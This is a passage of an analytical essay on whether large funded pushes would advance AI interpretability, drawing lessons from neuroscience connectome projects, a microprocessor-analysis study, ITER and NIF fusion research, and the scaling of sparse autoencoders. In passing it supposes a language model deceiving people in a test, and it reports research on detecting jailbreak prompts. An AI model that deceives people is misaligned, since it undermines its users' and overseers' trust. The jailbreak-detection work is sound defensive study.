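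A companion paper, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describes a neural network that learned to predict how mouse neurons respond to videos. The network could also predict some anatomy, such as a neuron's type, from the neuron's activity. This is roughly the reverse of the fly result, where wiring helped predict activity.

None of these three papers offers the improved learning algorithm that IARPA wanted. David Mumford, a mathematician, admired the plan in 2016 but said he was more sceptical about that part. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist on one of the teams, was happy to go ahead without a theory: "There's no idea. It's that the brain really exists, it's really complicated". In one sense he was right that the project could hardly fail, since any map would be new. For the same reason, it is difficult to use MICrONS as evidence that large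 datasets lead to explanations.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods could explain a system if they had complete data on it. The test used a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had removed the casing from several chips, photographed them under a microscope and worked out how 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. This connectome let them simulate the chip accurately enough to run Atari games.

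Any introductory course on computers includes a good explanation of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that control the other parts, including an arithmetic unit and registers, which each hold a number. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this the standard methods would recover. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

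The first analysis examined the chip's wiring. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections had already sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into some sensible groups, including transistors that store information between steps. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how the chip computes.

Next they damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with lesions, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

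The recordings were misleading in other ways. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as the firing of a neuron. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as neurons in the visual system can be, but none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, but larger groups switched together much more often than independent transistors would, a pattern that researchers also find in neurons. The average activity of each region had rhythms like a brain's, though in the chip these are by-products of the computation.

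To find out which regions influenced which, they used Granger causality, which compares two ways of predicting a signal *Y*:

*Y*ₜ = Σ *aₖ* *Y*ₜ₋ₖ + error

*Y*ₜ = Σ *aₖ* *Y*ₜ₋ₖ + Σ *bₖ* *X*ₜ₋ₖ + error

The first equation uses only *Y*'s own past, and the second adds the past of another signal, *X*. If the second predicts *Y* better, neuroscientists take this as a sign that *X* influences *Y*. On the chip, the method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in one game, and in another it found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Researchers could tell which results were right only because they had the chip's design.

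The last method did best. Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a combination of six time-varying patterns, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording had also set the number of patterns by hand, choosing six because it gave the most readable results.

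### Was the chip a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they rewire themselves as they learn. In a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program. Evolution also made brains highly specialised for certain tasks, so methods that work on them might reasonably fail on a chip.

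Jonas and Kording concede most of these differences but think many of them should make the chip easier to study. It is small and has no random noise, and an experimenter can reach every part of it. This makes it harder to argue that the same methods would do better on a brain. Still, the fly results count in Sejnowski's favour. The 26 studies that Lappalainen and colleagues checked their model against used ordinary recordings of fly neurons, and in those studies the tuning of single cells did reveal something about what the circuit computes.

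The experiment also tested methods rather than neuroscientists. A person who noticed the clock signal would probably have wondered what it was timing and designed another experiment. Jonas and Kording couldn't do much of this, because they only simulated the games starting up and didn't control which instructions the chip was running. They say lesions would have been far more meaningful with that control. Having the right idea in advance would also have helped, since someone who knows about adders can look for one.

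Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory agreed that it was unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes, though he thought "the right dataset will be useful". Jonas himself did not want to give up on large datasets, but he wanted more theories to test with them.

The experiment is better evidence that the methods can produce false discoveries than that they are useless. Several of them gave wrong or irrelevant results that would have looked publishable if they had come from a brain.

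### Why a trained network is easier

Interpretability researchers have even better access to their subject than Jonas and Kording had. Besides recording every activation without noise and switching off any neuron, they have other advantages over neuroscientists, which Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, lists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021):

- They know the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits. A connectome usually doesn't give this.
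- Many networks use the same weights in many places, so there are fewer different neurons to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of one image-recognition network, against 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain.
- They can start from random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a neuron, which helps to show what the neuron really responds to.
- They can edit any connection. In one case researchers rewrote part of a network by hand and put their version back into the model.
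- Everyone can study exactly the same network, while each animal's brain is different and eventually dies.

The simulated chip already had several of these advantages, including complete recordings, a full wiring diagram and easy interventions, but they were not enough. The main advantage a neural network adds is that researchers can write thousands of inputs that differ in one detail, such as whether a quotation opens with a single or a double mark, and so come close to isolating one computation. Experiments on the chip were also slowed by its simulator, which ran about a thousand times slower than the real chip. And because small changes to most of a network's activations have small effects on its output, researchers can calculate the approximate effect of changing each of them in a single pass, which isn't possible with transistors that are either on or off.

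The chip has one big advantage over a language model, because people already know how it works. If switching off a neuron stops a language model from deceiving people in a test, researchers may conclude that the neuron is specific to deception when it could just as well help the model keep track of who knows what. In that case, switching it off should also impair honest tasks that need the same skill. Gao and colleagues avoided this kind of mistake with their bracket circuit by predicting a new error and then finding it.

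Interpretability researchers could also follow Jonas and Kording's advice more directly by building networks whose workings they know, giving them to other teams without the answers, and seeing which tools recover the right explanation. This would cost very little compared with training a leading model. A tool that succeeded on these networks could still fail on a model that nobody designed, but one that failed even on these would be a poor candidate for a billion dollars of funding.

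### Should neuroscience make a very large bet now?

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether their field is ready for a project on the scale of the genome project. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of MICrONS argues that it is and proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion to start. The former manager writes that the fly connectome almost didn't happen. A private laboratory imaged the brain, MICrONS paid for tools to trace it, and the BRAIN Initiative supported the analysis, but nobody had planned for these efforts to fit together. The proposed institute could run several projects of around $100 million each, with permanent engineers and clear milestones.

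He also thinks the institute could pay for itself within a decade. Researchers in MICrONS founded 12 companies, which have brought in $350 million from sales and similar deals, more than three times the programme's $100 million budget. But that money went to the companies' owners, so it would not have repaid the government. One programme is also weak evidence that the institute could pay for itself.

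*Neuroscience needs to empower early-career researchers, not fund moon shots*, published in The Transmitter, makes the opposing case. It argues that 100 neuroscientists asked what a huge project should produce might give 50 different answers. Biologists also argued about the genome project, but many of them agreed that they would need the sequence sooner or later. Neuroscientists have no such agreement about connectomes, whole-brain recordings or large simulations. The article predicts that a majority would think any one of these was the wrong choice.

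He also worries about who would lead such a project. It would almost certainly be a senior scientist, and the project would probably expand an idea that funders had already supported for decades, drawing younger researchers to that idea because it had funding. The average age at which scientists win their first major independent NIH grant rose from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020. This argument applies less to interpretability, where many leading researchers are young, but a programme that hired most of the field could still commit them all to one person's method.

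The two sides are closer than they appear from the sums. The advocate of the institute wants several projects with different aims, and the critic supports what he calls medium bets. His example is Neuropixels, a thin probe that records hundreds of neurons at once. An international group developed the first version for $5.5 million, and the third cost about $13.5 million. A funder who could not choose between 50 answers could fund a $13.5 million project on each for $675 million.

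## Fusion research at ITER and the National Ignition Facility

Fusion researchers can express their goal as a single number, the energy they get out of a reaction divided by the energy they put in, while neuroscientists have no such number to aim for. Governments have paid for fusion experiments since the 1950s, but nobody has built a fusion power station.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and join only if they collide at very high speed, which takes a temperature of about 100 million degrees. Fuel this hot is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei, and it cools if it touches a wall.

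ITER, an international experiment under construction in the south of France, is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to keep the plasma away from its walls. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers to squeeze a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

### The Lawson condition and Q

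The gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the fuel from outside. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma must be to produce useful energy. The argument compares the heat it gains with the heat it loses:

1. A cubic metre of plasma with *n* fuel nuclei at temperature *T* (in units of energy) stores heat of 3*nT*. It loses 3*nT*/*τ* each second, where *τ* is the confinement time, a measure of how well the magnets insulate it.
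2. Fusion produces power *P* = *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4. Here *E* is the energy from one reaction, and ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature.
3. A fifth of *P* goes to helium nuclei, which stay in the plasma and heat it. Neutrons carry away the rest. Outside heating adds *P*/*Q*.

The temperature holds steady if the gains equal the losses:

*P*/5 + *P*/*Q* = 3*nT*/*τ*

Substituting for *P* and rearranging gives the Lawson condition:

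*nτ* = 12*T* / ((1/5 + 1/*Q*)⟨*σv*⟩*E*)

This version leaves out the heat that the plasma radiates as X-rays, so the real requirement is stricter. At a given temperature, going from *Q* = 1 to *Q* = 10 requires four times the *nτ*, because the bracket containing *Q* falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Increasing *nτ* by another 50% would bring a magnetic machine to ignition, where the plasma needs no outside heating.

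Multiplying *nτ* by the temperature gives the triple product, which lets researchers compare very different machines. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles data in which the best tokamak triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and the mid-1990s. No tokamak has beaten that record since. The triple product therefore let anyone see both the rapid progress and the thirty-year pause.

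The triple product can still mislead, because density and confinement time can make up for each other but not for a low temperature. Wurzel and Hsu give the example of an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories whose triple product would correspond to *Q* = 1 in a hot tokamak, although its fuel was far too cold to reach that gain. Even among tokamaks, an American machine holds the record for the triple product, but the highest *Q*, about two-thirds, came from the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain in 1997.

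### The ignition shot of December 2022

In a NIF experiment, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about the size of a peppercorn, and the recoil compresses the fuel inside. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15:

*Q* = 3.15 / 2.05 ≈ 1.5

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility ran the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than had gone into the target. The surplus was 1.1 megajoules, enough to bring about three litres of water to the boil.

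The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was only about 1% of the electricity used. A power station would also lose energy turning heat into electricity. If it converted 40% of the heat, it would need a *Q* of about 370 just to power lasers as inefficient as NIF's, or 25 if its lasers turned 10% of their electricity into light. NIF is mainly for nuclear weapons research and was never intended as a power station, but "net energy gain" in a headline could easily suggest otherwise.

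NIF has since improved its gain considerably. On 7 April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a *Q* of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). An earlier test of the same target design had reached a *Q* of 2.4. The laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the record still stood in March 2026, although damage to the optics had by then forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

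The triple product would not have shown this progress. It falls in NIF's best shots because the stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using it for NIF after the August 2021 shot, in which the fuel first heated itself faster than it lost heat. That shot released less energy than the lasers delivered, so it did not count as ignition under a definition the National Research Council had set in 1997. NIF's researchers did not meet that definition until 16 months later. Outsiders had chosen the test long before anyone knew the result, which made it hard for the laboratory to declare success early.

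### ITER's budget and schedule

ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (*Q*) of 10, for 400 seconds at a time. The helium nuclei from the reaction would supply another 100 megawatts of heating, twice as much as the outside sources. ITER will not generate electricity. Its size alone makes it hard to build, since it is nearly ten times as large and heavy as the biggest existing tokamaks.

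ITER's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six share the rest equally. The members contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash. Recent deliveries included shielding blocks and equipment for testing the magnets, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This arrangement gives each country's companies experience with fusion technology, but it also means nobody has a complete record of the costs.

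Published estimates of ITER's cost rose steeply. IEEE Spectrum's *Fusion Is Not Free* gives about €5.2 billion in 2006, when the members signed the agreement, and about €16 billion in 2010. The European Parliament's *European Joint Undertaking for ITER and the Development of Fusion Energy* gives roughly €19 billion for the plan that set the same 2019 start date.

| Plan | Construction cost | Planned start of operation |
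|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About €5 billion | 2016 |
| 2010 | €16 billion to €19 billion | 2019 |
| 2016 | About €20 billion | December 2025 |
| 2024 | A further €5 billion | 2034 |

These figures use different price levels and don't always cover the same items. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* reports that the US Department of Energy estimated ITER's cost at $65 billion by extrapolating from the American contribution, while ITER's director general stood by $22 billion.

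Each time the members agreed on a plan, the start was nine or ten years away. The last row exaggerates the latest delay, however. The old plan was to switch ITER on in 2025 for a brief test at low power, then take years to add the missing parts. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* quotes the current director general, Pietro Barabaschi, calling that test "really rather symbolic". The 2024 plan drops it and starts in 2034 with a more complete machine. The experiments that matter come three or four years later than in the old plan, with full magnetic energy moving from 2033 to 2036 and fusion with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039.

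In November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the nine modules of ITER's doughnut-shaped tokamak into place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, with the last two modules due by mid-2027. The engineers will then have to weld the modules into one sealed vessel.

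### Four kinds of delay

ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the project's delay to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and over-optimistic planning. These causes overlap, so nobody can say exactly how many years each one added.

Manufacturing caused some of ITER's most visible problems. Sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, arrived with edges that did not match well enough for welding. Engineers also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. They had to repair components that weigh hundreds of tonnes, some of which were already installed.

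Regulators also delayed the project. In early 2022 the French nuclear safety authority refused to let ITER start welding the vessel until the regulator had more information about the fit of the parts and the radiation shielding. But by June 2026 the authority had decided to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which saves time and money (ITER, 2026).

Shared governance made these problems harder to fix. Europe and South Korea each make some of the vessel's nine sections, which must fit together to within millimetres. The director general can't take work away from a member and give it to a better supplier. The EU's auditors also found weaknesses in how its fusion agency managed procurement and staff, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. A single government with good managers could have avoided some of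 these problems, but it would have had to pay the full cost.

ITER's list of causes doesn't include physics, but physics helps to explain why ITER has to be so large. Researchers know the equations that govern a plasma but often can't solve them for a whole machine, so they extrapolate from smaller experiments. In 1982 they discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating is strong enough. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that they had no reliable way to predict the necessary power until 2026.

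Physics was the main cause of delay at NIF. The facility opened in 2009, and its researchers planned to reach ignition by 2012. Their simulations had suggested that it would work, but the real capsules compressed unevenly and lost too much heat. The researchers had a finished machine and a steady budget, but they needed another ten years to work out what to change.

### The argument that fusion was starved of money

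Many fusion supporters blame the slow progress on governments' failure to provide the requested funding. They often cite the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which set out five funding paths. All but the slowest had a target date for a demonstration reactor, which would lead to commercial power stations.

| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars | Average per year |
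|---|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Possibly never | None given | None given |
| II. Moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

The averages are the totals divided by the number of budget years. Up to a point, faster programmes seemed to cost less, because they had fewer years of running costs. Path IV was the cheapest. Only path V cost much more, because it would have meant building many machines at the same time.

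Actual spending fell below even path I. The energy crisis eased, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that its priorities had changed. Congress then cut the fusion budget by 40% in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. There is still no demonstration reactor, as one would expect from path I.

The planners predicted what would happen if the government spent certain sums, but it never spent them. The outcome therefore can't prove or refute the dates for paths II to V. We would expect the same outcome if the plan was right or if it was far too optimistic and fusion would have been late however much the government spent.

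Other evidence helps a little in judging whether the plan would have worked with full funding. The planners assumed that each machine would work well enough to justify the next, and they said that the dates depended on how optimistic one was. Three years later the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought it premature to assume that anyone had identified all of fusion's problems. One large machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in Princeton, did get its money. It was supposed to start in mid-1981 and reach *Q* = 1, but it started in December 1982, first used a full deuterium-tritium mixture in 1993, and reached a *Q* of only about 0.3. NIF also had the money it needed and was ten years late.

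The triple product rose fastest while governments were building new tokamaks and stopped rising when they stopped. More money would probably have produced a machine like ITER decades earlier, but probably not a working power station by 1990, because too many of the steps depended on results nobody could guarantee.

The same unresolvable argument could easily arise about interpretability. If someone promises a solution for ten billion dollars and the funder provides one billion, a failure will be almost no evidence about whether ten billion would have been enough. A useful proposal would also state what the first billion should achieve.

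### Private companies and stronger magnets

Investors put $4.48 billion into fusion companies in the year to July 2026, bringing the six-year total to $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that about 70% of the companies in the same industry survey expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s. These companies need to attract investors, so their forecast deserves some scepticism.

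No company had reached *Q* = 1 by June 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded, has raised roughly $3 billion and says its tokamak, SPARC, is about 75% complete, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026).

SPARC relies on stronger magnets than ITER. A magnetic field of strength *B* can hold a plasma at a pressure roughly proportional to *B*², and at a given temperature, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. The achievable power per cubic metre therefore rises roughly as *B*⁴, so doubling the field allows about 16 times the power from the same volume. SPARC's field at the centre of the plasma should be about 12 tesla, compared with about 5 for ITER.

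Wurzel and Hsu's projections show what this could achieve. Both machines would run at about the same temperature. SPARC would have four times ITER's density and about a fifth of its confinement time, so a much smaller machine would reach 84% of ITER's *nτ*. They project SPARC's result for 2027 and ITER's for 2039, but SPARC's magnets will have to survive enormous forces.

High-temperature superconducting magnets were not a practical option when ITER's members settled its basic design in 2001. Physicists had discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986. These materials carry large currents in strong magnetic fields at temperatures where older superconductors fail, but manufacturers could not supply enough good-quality tape until long after 2001. By then, changing the magnets would have meant redesigning most of the machine and renegotiating which members made which parts.

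### Did the tokamak crowd out better designs?

The 1976 plan favoured the tokamak but kept several alternatives. These included magnetic mirrors, which are straight machines with stronger fields at the ends, and about half a dozen less developed ideas. High-field tokamaks were also an option. The planners intended to compare the options at set dates before choosing one for the demonstration reactor.

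As budgets fell, the US dropped many of the alternatives. In 1986 it finished a large $372 million mirror machine but never ran it. That year the Energy Research Advisory Board (1986) warned that focusing on the conventional tokamak too soon might delay an attractive commercial reactor if another design turned out to be better.

The tokamak still has the best results of any magnetic design. The highest triple product for a stellarator, a twisted version of the tokamak's doughnut shape, is about one-thirteenth of the tokamak record. Most private investors have also chosen tokamaks. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* counts €10.1 billion in magnetic fusion, mostly for tokamaks.

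This suggests the early choice was reasonable, but it doesn't show that it was the best one. The tokamak's lead partly reflects decades of extra funding, and investors prefer a design with plenty of data behind it. We can't know how well mirrors would work now if they had received the same money. Some companies are trying them again with the new magnets.

NIF is the best argument for funding alternative methods. Laser fusion passed *Q* = 1 before any tokamak did, and it didn't have to compete with tokamaks for money because the US nuclear weapons programme paid for it. An interpretability programme could similarly protect unpopular methods by giving part of its budget to funders who don't answer to the same committee. This protection matters more in interpretability than in fusion because interpretability researchers have already changed their minds about which method to pursue.

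### Can interpretability go faster?

Fusion research was slow even with a number to maximise and a largely known theory, both of which interpretability lacks. Researchers know the exact arithmetic of a neural network, much as physicists know the equations for a plasma, but they have no accepted theory of what the calculations do together. The usual measures of progress in interpretability are also indirect.

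Interpretability could still progress faster than fusion, because most of fusion's delays came from having to build enormous machines before finding out whether an idea worked. If ITER keeps to its plan, 38 years will pass between the basic design of 2001 and the first experiments with its real fuel. An interpretability researcher can often test an idea on an open model in a few hours, using existing computers.

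NIF is a closer comparison to interpretability than ITER, because its researchers also had a finished machine and needed to work out why it did not do what they wanted. But each attempt at NIF required a new precision-made target and a laser shot that could damage the optics. By May 2025, eight NIF shots had reached a *Q* above 1. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on a language model in a day, although they may find it much harder to tell which ones brought any progress.

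The speed of interpretability experiments also changes how a large budget should be used. Fusion research needed billions because there was no cheaper way to find out how a large plasma behaves. A small interpretability group can already run many of the experiments that might show a method to be wrong. A funder can therefore pay for these first, and should avoid an arrangement like ITER's, in which seven members committed themselves to one design for decades.

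Interpretability researchers have less time than fusion researchers because companies keep replacing the models under study. Plasma will behave the same way in 2039 as it did in 1976, so ITER's results will still be useful even if they arrive late.

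## The scaling up of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability has already had one concentrated push. Between 2023 and 2025, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all built larger and larger sparse autoencoders. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first success, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to interpretability methods. That is less than 1% of the illustrative budget, but the teams took a method that had worked on a tiny model and paid to repeat it on a much larger scale, as a large programme would probably have done.

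### Three features in two dimensions

The method depends on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a flat plane, and that the network has to keep track of three features. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

*d*₁ = (1, 0)

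*d*₂ = (−½, √3/2)

*d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the activations. To read the feature back, a later neuron multiplies the activations by that direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
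| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 (total −½) | 0 (total −½) |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | 0 (total −1) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, gives readings that are too low when two are, and fails completely when three are. It is therefore useful only if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000.

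A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment on a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network stored them along such directions.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that other causes can too. A network with three neurons and three features has room to give each feature its own neuron, but it might still tilt the directions so that every neuron responds to all three features.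 A neuron that fires for both cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, reading single neurons is hopeless, and researchers first have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for them with a second network in two parts. The encoder takes the activations *x* and calculates a strength *fᵢ* for each entry in a large dictionary:

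*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* − *bᵢ*)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the encoder's weights *eᵢ*, the thresholds *bᵢ* and the directions *dᵢ* to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many entries at once, and *λ* sets how strongly. Training does not specify what the entries should mean, so researchers look afterwards at the texts that activate each one and try to name it.

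If *λ* = 0.2 and training has already found the three directions above, a strength of 1 on the first entry rebuilds the activations (1, 0) exactly, with a loss of 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A strength of 0.9 gives a slightly lower loss of 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature a little. OpenAI later avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

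A more serious problem appears when features 1 and 2 occur together. With three entries, the lowest possible loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, with the entries for features 1 and 2 each at a strength of 0.8. A fourth entry pointing at (½, √3/2) could represent the pair alone, with a strength of 0.9 and a loss of 0.19. If the two features often appear together and the dictionary has room, training will tend to add that entry, and researchers will find four features in a network that uses three. A larger dictionary may list "red triangle" as well as "red" and "triangle", which is one reason the results depend on the settings.

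### From 512 neurons to millions of features

| Date | Team | Model | Size of dictionary | What the reconstruction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer language model | 4,096 features in the main version | About 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million features | Up to 35% of the variation in the activations |
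| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million features | As much performance as cutting training compute by about 90% |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 | Over 30 million features across more than 400 autoencoders | Varies with the layer and the sparsity |

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers took a layer of 512 neurons and found features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, most of which were invisible in any single neuron. A person who did not know which were features and which were neurons then rated both from 0 to 14 on how easy they were to interpret. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess at its meaning.

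Seven months later the same company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The new dictionaries had features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, flattery and deception. When the researchers set the bridge feature to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affected behaviour. But about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated. That dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Anthropic thought that finding every feature with its existing methods would take far more computing power than training the model had.

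OpenAI trained its largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Its researchers estimated that a complete map might need billions or trillions of features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals, and it released the results for free. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two open models and some layers of a third. It took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, needed about 110 petabytes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring sparse autoencoders, now also hosts sets for other open models, including one made by Alibaba.

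These amounts of computing are small by the standards of a megaproject. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so Gemma 2 9B, with about 9 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens, needed around 4 × 10²³ calculations. Gemma Scope used 15% as much, or about 6.5 × 10²². The chips in the illustrative $10 billion budget could do that in under an hour, if the stored data could reach them fast enough.

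The losses in the table are hard to compare, and some measures make them look smaller than they are. A common one compares the reconstruction with switching the layer off altogether. Suppose that a model's prediction error is 2.0, that it rises to 10.0 without the layer, and that it is 2.4 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss:

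(10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 0.95

But an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 is large for a language model, because developers have to use many times more computing power to achieve the last few tenths of improvement. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's sparse autoencoder study, basically agreed. Nanda agreed with the general point but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. Researchers have to insert autoencoders at several layers to trace a circuit, so the damage may add up.

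### Simpler probes did better

A dictionary with large errors could still be useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained detectors to identify harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak that had not appeared in training.

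The team compared the sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights fitted to labelled examples, and flags the prompt if the sum is above a threshold. The team expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few readable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

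It lost clearly:

- The linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A detector using one feature from the dictionary could not even fit the training examples.
- A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but distinctly worse on new ones.
- Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.
- A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on new jailbreaks. The autoencoder had apparently thrown away information that the detector needed.

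*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification tasks under difficult conditions where they should have had an advantage, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. In each condition, ordinary probes did better on average. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising early results kept disappearing once they had found a strong simple method to compare with.

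They also found that newer autoencoders, with better reconstruction at the same sparsity, were not noticeably more useful as probes. This weakens the case for measuring progress by the percentage of a network's activity that a dictionary explains, as Eric Ho proposed. Three teams had spent two years improving reconstruction, which may have had little to do with what they wanted.

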